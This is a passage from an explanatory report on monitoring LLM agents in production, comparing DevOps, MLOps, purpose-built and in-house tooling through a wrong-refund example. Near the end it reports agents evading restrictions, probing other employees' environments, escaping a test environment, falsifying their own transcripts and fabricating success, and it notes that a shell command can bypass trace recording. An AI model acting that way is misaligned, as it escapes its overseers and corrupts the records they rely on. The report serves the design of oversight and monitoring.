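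Small samples could instead cause false alerts, for example for a new agent with few users. With two categories and 100 runs in each period, random variation alone gives an average index of about 0.02. With 20 runs, the average is roughly 0.1. If nobody used a tool in the reference period, its old share is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Analysts usually merge such a category with another or substitute a small number for the zero.

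Drift monitoring is still useful for agents. It is cheap, needs no correct answers for comparison, and can reveal a gradual change across thousands of runs that nobody reads. After an alert, the shop would have to examine individual runs, which requires traces.

### Agent traces on MLOps platforms

The main MLOps products have added features for monitoring LLM agents. MLflow, an open-source platform that Databricks launched in 2018, introduced tracing in 2024. Once a developer turns on tracing for a supported framework or marks functions in the code, MLflow stores the model and tool calls with their inputs and outputs. Version 3, released in 2025, can link these traces to a particular version of the agent. It also lets people attach feedback to traces and lets an LLM judge score them.

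Weights & Biases, known for experiment tracking, offers a separate toolkit called Weave. A developer marks a function in the agent's code, and Weave records its inputs, its outputs and any marked functions it calls. Weave can also run several versions of an agent on the same test cases and compare their scores. A data-science team can keep its supplier, but its developers still have to learn a new library and add it to the agent, so extending an MLOps platform may take more work than it sounds.

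The large cloud companies rely on their DevOps products to monitor agents. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore sends agent traces to CloudWatch, Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine sends them to Cloud Trace, and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry sends them to Application Insights. All three destinations are general monitoring services. Amazon also offers the MLOps tool MLflow as a managed service within SageMaker, its machine-learning platform. A company that builds agents in one of these clouds may end up using both DevOps and MLOps tools without choosing between them.

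Teams have a reason to keep both DevOps and MLOps tools. An MLOps trace often ends at the tool call, because the engineers who run the order service send its spans to their own DevOps tool. For the parcel question, the trace would show that the lookup returned old data, but probably not that the database had timed out. DevOps tools rarely hold the test cases and past versions that a developer needs to check whether a new prompt is better than the old one.

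### A healthy status and a wrong refund

The main objection to both families is that they were built to detect software errors, which silent failures don't produce. *What Is AI Observability?* (Imoh, 2026), a guide for developers, raises this objection, and Sentry accepts it, at least for older tools. In Sentry's example, a standard tool shows that a chat request succeeded in 4.2 seconds. The agent had made five model calls, and in the third it chose the wrong tool. That tool returned outdated information, which the model then summarised accurately.

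Steinder and Franke explain why adding more health checks wouldn't solve the problem. Kubernetes uses a yes-or-no check to decide whether a program is alive. An agent that refunds the wrong orders all day would pass every time. They add that asking the agent for its own status wouldn't help either, because a capable agent under pressure may fabricate success.

Vendors reply that the objection describes their old products. Both families can now store prompts, tool calls, results and quality scores. OpenTelemetry's vocabulary has included a standard format for evaluation scores since version 1.38, and Honeycomb lets developers attach such scores to spans and search them together with cost and response time. IBM's *Advancing AI operations with AI Agent and LLM Observability* (2026) announces similar features for Instana, its DevOps monitoring tool. Instana can use an LLM judge to score accuracy,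 relevance and consistency, regularly or after the model or prompt changes. It also learns the normal range of an agent's performance, behaviour and cost, and flags departures from it.

This reply answers the claim that DevOps and MLOps tools can hold only technical data, but it doesn't show that they would catch a given mistake. As Wang notes, OpenTelemetry provides a place for evaluation scores but doesn't do the evaluation. Instana's learned baselines might not help with the refund run either, because its duration and cost were normal, and a £600 refund is not unusual for a shop that sells laptops.

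| Family | What the original version shows of the refund run | What the extended version shows |
|---|---|---|
| DevOps | A successful web request of normal length, with calls to the account, order and payment services | The same request with all seven steps inside it. If content capture is on, also the customer's message, both orders and the £600 refund |
| MLOps | One more refund in the monthly count and almost no change in the drift index | All seven steps with their inputs and outputs, the version of the prompt if the shop tracks it, and a score if the shop has set up a check |

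The original DevOps tool might come closer to revealing the error than the table suggests. If the developers of the payment service had attached order numbers and amounts to their spans, the tool would show a £600 refund for order B, but not the customer's message asking for a £60 refund for a pair of headphones. An extended tool can put the customer's request and the refund in the same trace, where a person or a rule can compare them.

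The choice of check then matters more than the choice of family. A general relevance score could easily pass the refund run. A rule that compares the two amounts would flag it, but the shop has to write that rule itself, and a vendor's standard scores are unlikely to include it. The rule would probably also take effect too late to stop the payment, since a span normally reaches the monitoring tool only after its operation has finished.

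MLOps platforms have an advantage once somebody has found the error. A developer can save the customer's message and the two orders as a test case, then run every new version of the agent on it before release. The agent may choose differently each time, so the developer should run the case several times and measure how often it selects order A. A collection of these cases is the closest equivalent to the test data that data scientists use to compare classifiers. The collection contains only mistakes that someone has already found, so the shop still has to find the first wrong refund in its traces.

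## The case for purpose-built agent monitoring tools

Companies that sell purpose-built tools for agents argue that older products monitor the wrong unit. DevOps tools were designed to monitor requests and MLOps platforms to monitor models, but an agent's success depends on whether its whole run achieved what the user wanted.

LangChain, which sells the purpose-built tool LangSmith, argues in *Improve agent quality with Insights Agent and Multi-turn Evals, now in LangSmith* (2025) that monitoring focused on uptime doesn't show whether an agent is meeting its users' goals, and that tests before release cover only the situations developers thought of. LangSmith can therefore use an LLM judge to evaluate a whole conversation after it ends, scoring what the user was trying to do, whether the agent did it, and how it got there. Suppose the customer in the refund run had written back, "That's far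 more than I paid for the headphones." A judge that read both exchanges would have much better evidence of the mistake than one that read only the first.

Purpose-built products no longer stand out for recording alone, since DevOps and MLOps tools can now store prompts, tool calls and scores too. LangChain acknowledged this in a talk at Datadog's conference. According to the talk's abstract, *Closing the Agent Improvement Loop* (Datadog), teams building agents already have logs and traces, and the hard part is measuring quality, writing tests and improving the agent. The case for a purpose-built tool now depends mainly on what it lets people do with a trace.

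### An early list of what to trace

In November 2024, Dong and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposed a list of what an agent monitoring tool should record. They had reviewed the available tools and concluded that most focused on model metrics and prompts, with little support for goals, plans and tool use. They classed only four of the 16 tools they listed as made for agents, including Datadog. They classed the other 12, including LangSmith and Langfuse, as made for language-model applications in general.

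Their taxonomy gives each kind of agent activity its own type of span:

| Span | What it should hold | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Role and persona | Customer-service agent |
| Reasoning | Context, retrieved knowledge, rules applied, conclusion | Why the agent chose order B, if the model wrote a reason |
| Planning | Goal, constraints, earlier plans | Refund the headphones |
| Workflow | Tasks, their order, records of similar work | Find the customer, find the order, refund it |
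| Task | Description and status | "Refund the returned item", completed |
| Tool | Name, version, settings, inputs and outputs | Refund tool, order B, £600 |
| Model call | Model, version, settings | Steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 |
| Evaluation | Test cases, measures, results | Empty unless the shop has set up a check |
| Guardrail | Action taken and its target | Empty unless the shop has set a limit |

The spans follow from one another. Reasoning produces a plan, the plan becomes a workflow, and the workflow consists of tasks that use tools and models. Memory has no span of its own and appears only as a source of retrieved knowledge or past records.

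The most useful idea here is to record the goal in the same trace as the tool call. If the goal is "Refund the headphones" and the tool call refunds a laptop, a reviewer can see the mismatch even if the customer never mentioned an amount. However, an agent that loops between model and tools produces no separate plan or workflow to record, so its developers would have to make it write one or leave those spans empty. Dong and colleagues left testing the taxonomy on real systems to future work. At least one popular product uses a shorter list. Langfuse's *Clarifications* (2026) lists model calls, tools, agents, retrievers, chains, embeddings, evaluators and guardrails, but no type for a goal, a plan or memory.

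### Capturing and reading a run

To use a purpose-built tool, developers first instrument their agent. LangChain provides integrations for common frameworks and model providers, including LangGraph, OpenAI, Anthropic and CrewAI, which capture inputs and outputs automatically. For other code, developers mark the functions they want to trace. LangSmith calls each span a "run", which can confuse newcomers because a single refund produces several runs. Developers can group traces from the same conversation into a thread by giving them a shared identifier.

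A reviewer can then read the thread as a conversation. LangSmith's trajectory view removes the nesting and lists the messages from the user, the model and the tools in order. In the refund run, the customer's request for £60, the two orders and the call to refund order B would appear one below another. A nested trace contains the same information, but the reviewer would have to open several spans to find it. Langfuse has a similar session view and a graph that can collapse repeated steps into one node.

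### Replaying from a chosen step

If the reviewer suspects that the mistake happened at step 5, a developer can restart the run from just before that step. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, can save checkpoints of an agent's state during a run. LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes two ways to restart from a checkpoint. A replay continues from the saved state, while a fork continues from an edited version of it and leaves the original history intact. In both cases, steps before the checkpoint keep their saved results and later steps run again.

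Restarting a run with one step corrected is a practical version of a formal test for finding the faulty step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, take the test from earlier research. Let σ be the run, and let f(σ) be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let g(σ, i) be the run with step i corrected. Step i is at fault if

f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1

Step 5 meets the test because replacing order B with order A there would turn the failed refund into a correct one. Step 6 also meets it, because correcting the order number as it was sent to the payment service would have the same effect. A developer should therefore look for the earliest step that qualifies.

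The survey calls this definition limited because the cause can be outside the run, for example in the prompt. If the shop's prompt didn't include an instruction to match the item to the order, correcting step 5 would fix that refund, but later refunds could still go wrong. A replay can also succeed by chance, so the developer should first replay the unchanged run several times to see how often it fails.

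LangChain warns that replaying a run from a checkpoint resends the model calls and API requests that come after it. Replaying the refund run from before step 5 could therefore pay the customer twice and cost the shop another £600. LangChain's development tool, Studio, offers two safer methods. A developer can copy the production conversation to a local agent, which the shop could connect to a test payment service, or rerun a single model call with a different prompt or model without running the rest of the agent.

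These checkpoints are a feature of LangGraph, so agents built without it need their own way to save and restore state. Even in LangGraph, an agent nested inside another has no checkpoints between its own steps by default, so a developer can only restart it from the beginning. Langfuse doesn't run agents. Its users can reopen a recorded model call in a test area, but whether they can resume a run midway depends on the framework they used to build the agent.

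### From a label to a test

The developer also needs to know how common the mistake is. Langfuse's *Error analysis* recommends that teams read traces and describe each fault in their own words before choosing categories, because standard evaluators can miss faults specific to an application. In its example, a team selects about 100 representative traces and writes notes on 30 to 50 of them. The team groups the notes into named failures, such as "wrong order", then labels the whole set and calculates how often each failure occurs.

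A random sample of 50 traces works well for finding common failures but usually misses rare ones. If the agent refunded the wrong order in one run out of 20, the sample would have a 92% chance of including an example. If it did so in one run out of 500, the chance would be below 10%.

User feedback can point reviewers to runs they would otherwise miss. Dong and colleagues distinguish explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from implicit feedback, such as whether the user accepts the result. Explicit ratings are easy to collect but often sparse and uninformative. Neither kind would help much with the refund run, because the overpaid customer has little reason to complain.

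After labelling the failure, the developer can add it to a set of test cases. Langfuse lets developers do this with one click, and LangChain lets them save an individual step after editing its input and output. Editing is essential here because the recorded output is wrong. If the developer saved step 5 unchanged as the reference, future versions would pass the test by refunding the laptop.

Tests made from real conversations can reveal problems that tests made from invented ones miss. *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft used a language model to play the customer when testing an agent. The agent succeeded in 90% of the tests, then performed poorly with real riders. The simulated riders were polite and patient and gave detailed answers, while real riders were impatient and answered in one or two words. Lyft trained a new simulator on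 what riders had actually written, which made the tests harder and narrowed the gap.

The next step is to change the prompt or a tool. Langfuse stores each prompt as a numbered version, and the agent fetches whichever version has the "production" label. A team can switch to a new version, or back to an old one, by moving the label, without a software release. Langfuse also links model calls to the prompt version they used, so the team can compare cost, response time and scores between versions. The shop could add an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to match the returned item to the order. To make the refund tool require the item's name, its developers would have to change the tool's code.

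Finally, the developer runs the new version on the test cases. Langfuse can include these experiments in the automatic checks on a code change and block the change if the scores are too low. But a team can also put a prompt into use by moving a label, which doesn't change the code, so the prompt could bypass this check unless the team runs the experiment separately.

### Grouping similar runs

Reading traces one at a time becomes impractical with thousands of runs a day, so several products use language models to sort them. LangChain says that LangSmith's version, Insights, by default summarises up to 500 traces from the past week and groups the summaries into categories and subcategories. It then summarises a sample of new conversations and assigns each to the best-fitting category. A team can also define properties for the model to look for, such as signs of a dissatisfied customer.

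Grouping is good for learning what customers ask for and which kinds of request cause trouble, but it is a weak way to find a rare mistake. Insights initially sets a sampling rate that should give it about 1,000 conversations a week, so a shop with 10,000 conversations a week would start at 10%. The refund run would then have a 90% chance of never being analysed. Even if it were analysed, it could easily end up under "refund requests" with all the correct refunds.

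LangChain presents Engine, a newer LangSmith feature, as a replacement for reading traces, spotting patterns and writing fixes by hand (*Introducing LangSmith Engine*, Tannyhill, 2026). According to LangChain, Engine looks for errors, unusual behaviour and wrong answers that raise no error. It collects the traces that show a recurring problem, diagnoses the cause, and proposes a code change and new test cases. Engine never merges the change itself, so a developer has to approve it.

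If reviewers repeatedly dismiss one kind of issue, Engine lowers its severity, though never below "low". This reduces false alarms, but a reviewer who wrongly dismisses several mistaken refunds could push later ones down the list. Engine also starts no new scans once the customer reaches its spending limit, so someone needs to watch that limit. LangChain described automatic testing of Engine's proposed fixes as a planned next step. Its evidence that Engine works includes a customer's praise for the diagnoses, but that praise includes no figures on how many failures Engine finds or misses.

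VentureBeat contrasts Engine with Arize Phoenix, HoneyHive and Weights & Biases because Engine handles everything from detecting a failure to drafting a fix. Other kinds of supplier are adding similar functions, so a buyer can't assume that only purpose-built tools have them. Datadog's *Patterns* describes a feature that groups agent traffic by topic. AWS offers a service that identifies recurring failures, writes a revised prompt and lets the customer compare it with the old one on live traffic.

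### How the other products compare

Arize offers two monitoring products, AX and Phoenix. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) describes Arize AX as a hosted service for large companies that traces agents, scores their answers and lets developers test new prompts on production data. Its assistant, Alyx, searches the logs for faults and suggests code improvements. Arize Phoenix is a free tool for developers who want to find faults on their own machines.

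Braintrust focuses on comparing and scoring outputs. Whiting reports that Braintrust built its own database for searching large agent traces quickly and, in February 2026, added Topics, which groups production traces by recurring patterns.

AgentOps is the name of a product as well as of the wider field. In Dong and colleagues' 2024 comparison, the product was one of only two tools with all seven features they looked for: customisation, prompt management, evaluation, feedback, monitoring, tracing and guardrails. Such comparisons date quickly. This one lists no prompt management for Arize, whose current product has a workspace for designing and testing prompts. Wang and colleagues give only representative examples in their more recent comparison and note that many unlisted tools have similar functions. Either table can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but the buyer should then check each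 product's current documentation.

### An airline's concierge agent

LATAM Airlines has used LangSmith since it launched a concierge agent on its consumer website. DeVries reports that the agent serves 4,000 users a day. A supervising agent passes requests to six specialist agents, so a wrong answer could come from the supervisor's choice of specialist or from the specialist's work. LATAM has changed this design substantially since launch. DeVries's colleague Frisinger concluded that none of the changes would have been possible without traces showing where the system had failed.

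The account supports the claim that traces help developers redesign an agent. It doesn't show that LangSmith helped more than another tracing tool would have, because it includes no comparison, failure rate or time saved. DeVries and Frisinger work for 8th Light, a consultancy that builds agents, and heard the story at LangChain's own conference, where satisfied customers are more likely to speak.

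### Developers, operators and compliance staff

Turning traces into tests is mostly software development. Replays, test sets and prompt experiments help the person who repairs the agent, but an operator on the evening shift needs to know which customers are affected and how to stop further payments. A compliance officer needs a reliable record of who saw or changed what.

Langfuse replies that people outside engineering can edit prompts, run experiments and review answers. Its example is a marketing manager at the design company Canva who set up an LLM judge to monitor tone of voice without an engineer's help. DeVries reports a more substantial case from Chime, a financial technology company. Chime's compliance staff used to explain the rules at the start of a project and approve or block the result at the end. They now help write the tests, and developers learn of compliance problems within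 hours.

Chime's approach is a strong reply where staff can express a rule as a test. For record-keeping, companies that host Langfuse themselves need an enterprise licence for audit logs, retention policies and project-level access rights, although tracing and evaluation are free. LangChain's hosted service deletes traces after 180 days, or after 14 days if they come from experiments and nobody adds feedback. Test sets don't expire, so the refund run could remain available as a test case long after the surrounding traces were deleted. That suits developers better than auditors, who may need runs that nobody chose to save.

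### One integration per agent, and a second store

A purpose-built tool can't trace an agent that nobody has connected to it. Vendors offer ready-made integrations that make it easier to connect agents built on common frameworks, and Langfuse lists more than 100. But teams still have to mark custom steps by hand, and someone has to know that each agent exists.

Langfuse also offers a gateway, a single address through which a company's software calls its model providers. The gateway can record the input and output of each model call, so developers don't have to instrument each of the agent's steps. For the refund run, it would record steps 1, 3, 5 and 7. Because an agent's harness adds each tool result to the next prompt, those four records would include both orders and the model's request to refund order B. They would not include the payment service's record of the transaction. The gateway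 also would not record calls that an agent made directly to a provider.

Critics also object that a separate tool creates a second store of telemetry, so the agent's wrong answer about the parcel could be recorded in one system and the database timeout that caused it in another. Vendors point to shared standards, such as OpenTelemetry, which Langfuse's libraries build on. Langfuse customers can also export their data to their own storage. A team can also send the same spans to both tools and use the trace identifier to move between them. This solves much of the technical problem, but the company must then manage two sets of access rights and deletion dates, and possibly two copies of its customers' messages.

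According to LangChain's *Know what your agents are really doing*, LangSmith receives traces in the background, so an agent keeps running normally if LangSmith fails. This is a clear advantage of having a separate monitoring system, but if a shop relies on LangSmith to catch bad refunds, the agent could keep paying them undetected during an outage.

### What a reviewer would still have to do

In a purpose-built tool, a reviewer could read the customer's message, both orders and the £600 refund as one conversation, see which prompt version the agent had used, and rerun the decision at step 5. Langfuse also lets users score live traces with checks written in ordinary code, so the shop could run its rule comparing the two amounts there.

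Without such a rule, the run might never reach a reviewer, since Engine looks for recurring problems and this could be the first mistake of its kind. If the customer had written only "please refund my order", the reviewer would have to find out which item the customer had returned, perhaps from warehouse records. Those records wouldn't be in the trace, because the agent never consulted them.

Reruns could show how often the agent selects order B and whether a new prompt helps, but they might not show why the agent selects that order. The reviewer would still have to choose between changing the prompt, changing the refund tool and requiring approval for large payments.

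## The case for building in-house

The checks that would have stopped the £600 refund all depend on facts a vendor would have to get from the shop, such as which items came back to its warehouse and how large a refund needs an employee's approval. Those who favour building argue that only the organisation running an agent can define a correct outcome, so it has to write the important checks itself whatever software it buys. They also point out that agent records contain customers' messages and account details, which a company may not want to send to another supplier. Agents change quickly, so a product may not keep up. A company with one or two agents may need little more than a log and a few rules.

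Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* offers decent evidence for the argument about correct outcomes. The company's engineers first relied on standard text metrics, including ROUGE, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of the two answers. Some answers scored well on ROUGE without citing their source, and others scored well on BERTScore while naming files that didn't exist. Dropbox then turned to LLM judges, which can check facts and citations directly.

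Even Datadog built its own evaluation platform for an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton recalls that a new feature improved one type of investigation while others got worse. Nothing crashed, no test failed, and the team had no reliable way to detect the decline.

### A log and a few rules

Every prompt and tool call already passes through the harness, so the shop's developers could add code there that writes a database row after each step, recording the run identifier, step number, time, prompt version, tool name, arguments and result. If they also stored the customer's message, an employee could reconstruct the refund run without special software.

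The rules would run between steps 5 and 6, before any money moves. Suppose the finance department writes an obvious rule that a refund can't exceed the order's price. That rule would allow the £600 refund, because the agent chose order B, which cost £600. Other rules would do better here, but each has gaps.

| Rule | What the harness compares | Result in the refund run | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
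| Refund no more than the order's price | £600 refund with £600 price of order B | Payment goes ahead | A full refund for the wrong order |
| Refund no more than the customer requested | £600 refund with £60 in the message | Payment stops | An inflated claim, or a message with no amount |
| Refund only orders that came back | Order B with the warehouse's list of returns | Payment stops | A second refund for the same return |

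The price rule is still worth having. If a customer demanded £600 for the £60 headphones and the agent agreed, it would be the only one of the three to stop the payment. It also has to count earlier refunds, or the agent could refund the same order twice:

earlier refunds + new refund ≤ price paid

Ordinary code can make these comparisons almost instantly. Artefact recommends using simple rules or small classifiers first, since an LLM judge often adds hundreds of milliseconds and may not apply a policy consistently. It also recommends logging every intervention, including what triggered it, the content before and after, and what happened next. The shop could then see how often a rule had blocked a legitimate refund.

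### Elastic's store of conversations

Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, has published one of the more detailed accounts of an in-house system. Elastic runs five assistants for customers, support engineers and sales staff. The tools it lists for them mostly search documents and fetch records, so a mistake may mislead someone but is unlikely to move money.

In *Elastic's AI Year in Review*, Blaisure and Juneja (2026) explain that all traffic to the language models passes through one gateway. An LLM judge scores each thread (a group of messages on one topic) from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, tone and resolution. Another model writes a free-text description of what the user wanted. Each thread also gets a label showing whether the search for supporting documents found relevant material, only loosely related material, or nothing.

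Elastic writes the scores, labels, token counts and short summaries to a searchable evaluation index. It keeps the full conversations separately and replaces users' identities with codes. Product teams and managers can therefore study the results without reading anyone's messages. According to an earlier Elastic engineering post, the company stores monitoring data for its support assistant in a different cluster from production data, such as help articles.

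In 2025 the system processed 955,020 messages in 209,220 threads. The average score was 9.45, and about 2.4% of threads, or roughly 5,000, scored 3 or less. That is about 14 a day, which one person could plausibly read. Blaisure and Juneja don't report how many threads staff actually read, or how long bad answers went unnoticed.

The scores did lead to some useful findings. Threads with relevant documents averaged 9.81 and threads with no documents 9.18, but threads with loosely related documents averaged only 8.15. Elastic concluded that its search should return nothing when no document is relevant enough, though harder questions may account for part of the gap because the comparison doesn't control for difficulty. Sessions above 50,000 tokens averaged 9.74, and many came from engineers doing complex work, although the team had suspected that very long sessions meant a user was going in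 circles. A standard alert for high token use would have flagged some of the highest-scoring conversations for review.

The judge's scores are weaker evidence that an answer was correct. In one thread, the assistant wrote code for Elastic's .NET library that looked valid but could not run. The user noticed and corrected it, and the thread received 4 out of 10 for technical accuracy. A reviewer who read only threads with scores of 3 or less would have missed the error. If the user had copied the code and left, the judge would have had less reason to lower the score.

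Separating scores from conversations would also cause trouble in the refund run, because a summary such as "Customer requested a refund and the agent issued it" would be accurate but leave out the order and the amount. The shop would have to store the order and amount as separate fields or give reviewers access to the full text.

Elastic built all this on software that it sells, so the account is partly an advertisement. A company without that platform, or without engineers who know it, would have much more work to do.

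### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

OpenAI built a monitor that can interrupt an agent during a run. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. The company paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added the monitor.

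The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, which checks on single actions can miss. Suppose the shop's agent may pay refunds below £100 without approval. If it split a £600 refund into seven payments of about £86, each payment would pass, and only a check that considered them together would reveal the problem. When OpenAI's monitor detects something suspicious, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the actions and decides whether the model should continue.

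To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were low-severity. It gives no counts, detection times or false-alarm rate, and notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat its original behaviour in a replay. OpenAI restored limited access and had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks before publishing its account. It was still adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

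OpenAI had a strong case for building in-house, because no vendor could have tested a product on a model that only OpenAI's staff could use. Most companies use models that monitoring vendors can use too. OpenAI could also ask the person who started a run to review it when it was paused, since that person was an employee with no obvious reason to approve a mistake. The shop couldn't ask a customer to review a £600 refund, because the customer would benefit if it were approved by mistake.

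### How Shopify checks its judges

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has put much of its effort into making its LLM judges reliable. *How Shopify Built Sidekick*, from the newsletter theaiengineer, reports that Sidekick, Shopify's assistant for merchants, handles thousands of conversations a day. That is too many for people to read, so LLM judges grade them. To test a judge, Shopify samples real conversations and has at least three product experts label each one.

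How often a judge agrees with the experts can be misleading. If 95% of the shop's refunds were correct, a judge that approved every refund would agree with the experts 95% of the time and catch no mistakes. The shop would need to measure separately how many wrong refunds the judge flagged and how many correct ones it flagged.

Shopify's *Building production ready agentic systems* says that LLM judges with instructions like "Rate this 0-10" give a false sense of security, but Blaisure and Juneja recommend using a judge with a 1-to-10 scale from the first day. Lyft's approach is closer to Shopify's. ZenML, a software company that collects case studies, reports that Lyft replaced generic metrics for its customer-support agent with yes-or-no outcomes for specific tasks and checked them against human labels.

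Yes-or-no outcomes are probably better for silent failures. Checking whether the agent refunded the item that the customer returned gives a count of wrong refunds and a list of runs to examine. When the average score falls from 9.18 to 8.15, it is hard to tell how many answers were wrong. Elastic's scale is more useful for comparing large groups of conversations, which is mainly how Elastic used it.

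### Outside tracing with in-house evaluation

Companies that build in-house rarely write everything themselves. Artefact found that they typically combine vendors' tools with their own logging and evaluation queues, because no single product covered the whole process. Commonly, an open-source library such as OpenTelemetry's or Langfuse's produces the spans, the company stores them in its own database, and its staff write the checks. This division makes sense because model calls look much the same at any company, while whether a refund is correct depends on each company's policy. The company also keeps control of the stored records, although customers' messages still go to an outside provider if it rents its model or its LLM judge.

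Canva traces its support agent with an outside tool, Langfuse, but does its own evaluation, according to Conffab's *How Canva built an Agentic Support Experience using Langfuse Observability*, a summary of a talk by Canva's staff. The staff built a set of cases with known correct answers to decide when the agent should pass a customer to a person. Product managers can use these cases to test prompt changes without an engineer's help.

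Canva also uses shadow runs, in which a new version processes live requests without affecting the customers who sent them. These runs produce about 10,000 traces a day, giving the team real data before launch. As with replays, a shop that copied the method would have to disconnect its refund tool first.

Someone still has to read the traces. Langfuse (2026) describes a routine for its own documentation chatbot that a company could copy with or without Langfuse's product. Alerts go to the team's Slack channel when costs, response delays or disagreement from users exceed a threshold. Staff then review two queues, one of flagged conversations and one of a general sample. Langfuse estimates that about 80% of the value, especially early on, comes from a person looking at the data. That figure is a guess, and Langfuse sells review queues, but the general sample is a good idea because the refund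 run would trigger none of those alerts and could reach a reviewer only through that queue.

### Keeping the system working

Critics of building say that an in-house tool is cheap to build at first but expensive to maintain. Grafana Labs' *How to build a trust platform for your agent* (2026) describes how the company's own assistant went from an internal experiment to general release in a little over six months. As several teams changed the assistant's prompt, tools and harness, the custom dashboards could no longer keep up. Grafana Labs tells this story to promote its agent monitoring product, but if a company that has built dashboards for years had this problem, a retailer could easily have it too. How fast agents change is therefore a weak argument for building unless the company can change its monitoring just as fast.

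Evaluation also takes time. ZenML reports that Lyft developed its system over about two years. Ung and Sharma (2026), two of the people behind it, explain in *Build Evals That Actually Matter* how they connect pre-release tests, monitoring of live conversations and decisions about when to launch. Artefact's interviews suggest that testing can take 30 to 50% of an agent's development time, particularly in regulated or high-risk work. A company that buys a product would still have to do much of this work, because it must choose the test cases and decide which answers are correct.

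In-house systems can also depend on very few people. If the engineer who wrote the shop's refund rules left, the rules would keep running, but the remaining staff might not know why one of them exempts orders from before 2024. Wu's personal assistant is an extreme case, since its owner ran it himself. Using common formats and writing down the reason for each rule reduce this risk. The hybrid approach also reduces it, because outside maintainers look after the tracing code.

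### When builders grade their own agent

A team that monitors its own agent may overlook the same problems in the monitoring that it overlooked when building the agent. A developer who didn't think to tell the agent to check that a returned item matches the order may not think to write a monitoring rule for that check either. Artefact warns of a similar problem with models, "circular evaluation", in which an LLM judge overlooks an agent's mistakes because both use the same or a similar model. It recommends choosing a judge from a different model family, withholding the agent's instructions from the judge, and regularly comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels.

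The builders also decide how serious a failure is. OpenAI judged the actions its monitor missed to be low-severity. In one, the model explored other computing environments without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. An outside reviewer might have rated that as more severe.

Estimates of an agent's value raise the same concern. Elastic's *7 lessons for IT leaders on using observability to monitor AI applications* reports that internal AI applications saved $2.5 million of staff time in six months. Elastic multiplied the number of uses by the minutes it assumed each use saved and by a standard labour cost. For instance, it assumed that each case summary saved about five minutes, and it checked such figures with the teams concerned. If a summary saved only three minutes, that part of the total would be about two-thirds too high. Blaisure and Juneja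 acknowledge that such savings returned no money to the budget.

Companies that build in-house can still use outside help. Shopify worked with Toloka, a data-labelling company, to improve the judges for Sidekick's specialised skills. Toloka warns that an agent and its judge can both do well in tests and then become less accurate when real merchants phrase questions in their own way. Toloka sells services to address this problem, so its account is not neutral. A cheaper option is to have another team in the same company audit the agent. Artefact suggests doing these audits in rotation.

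Buying a product doesn't remove the problem, because the team that built the agent usually configures the product's checks too. Whichever option the shop chooses, someone outside that team should help decide what counts as a wrong refund and read a random sample of runs.

### Custom tools and narrow agents

Artefact warns that custom-built tools, like deterministic logic, can limit a company to narrow workflows. The refund rules, for example, cover only one tool. If the shop also wanted the agent to issue vouchers or redirect parcels, the developers would have to write new rules first, leave the new tools unchecked, or decide not to add them. The difficulty grows when several departments build agents and each keeps its own kind of log. Artefact warns that a company may then be unable to tell which agents are active or who is responsible for them.

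Artefact, which advises companies on such projects, doesn't name a company that was held back by tools it built in-house. The warning applies more to the checks than to the log. A harness that records every tool call will record a voucher as easily as a refund, and a shared trace format lets departments combine their records. If the agent only issues refunds, a few narrow rules may be all the shop needs. If it will take on new tasks every month, the shop needs people who can write and test rules for each new tool before it goes live.

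## What the records contain and what they miss

A check can only use what has been recorded, which depends heavily on where the recording happens. It can happen in the agent's own code, at a gateway between the agent and its model or tools, in the operating system, or in the systems the agent acts on. Each place yields different information about the same run, and a different team usually controls each one.

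### One refund, recorded in different places

| Where | What it would record of the refund run | What it would miss | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | The customer's message, both orders, the request to refund order B | Functions that developers forgot to mark, and what the payment service did with the request | The agent's developers |
| Gateway to the model | The prompts and responses of steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 | The payment itself, and model calls that bypass the gateway | A central platform team |
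| Gateway to the tools | The two lookups, the £600 refund request and the replies | The customer's message, and tools that the agent reaches another way | A central platform team |
| Operating system | The agent's process and its network connections | What the connections were for, unless the tool can also read the traffic | Whoever runs the machine |
| Payment service | £600 paid for order B through the agent's account | The customer's message and the reason for the payment | The owner of the service |

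Recording inside the agent's code gives the fullest account, because that code handles the message, the tool results and the prompt version. Most monitoring products depend on this method, but it captures only what passes through instrumented code. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single shell command is enough to bypass this recording. If a coding agent runs a script, the trace records the command and its output, but not any other programs the script starts, files it opens or servers it contacts.

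An agent with enough control over its environment may also be able to falsify the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices to investigate part of the incident. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

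OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different records, but neither report makes this clear. METR took no payment for its work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

Falsified transcripts are a good argument for keeping at least one record that the agent can't reach. Steinder and Franke come to the same conclusion from the history of operating systems. They list an auditable trace among the guarantees that a platform must provide because an agent's code can't provide them for itself.

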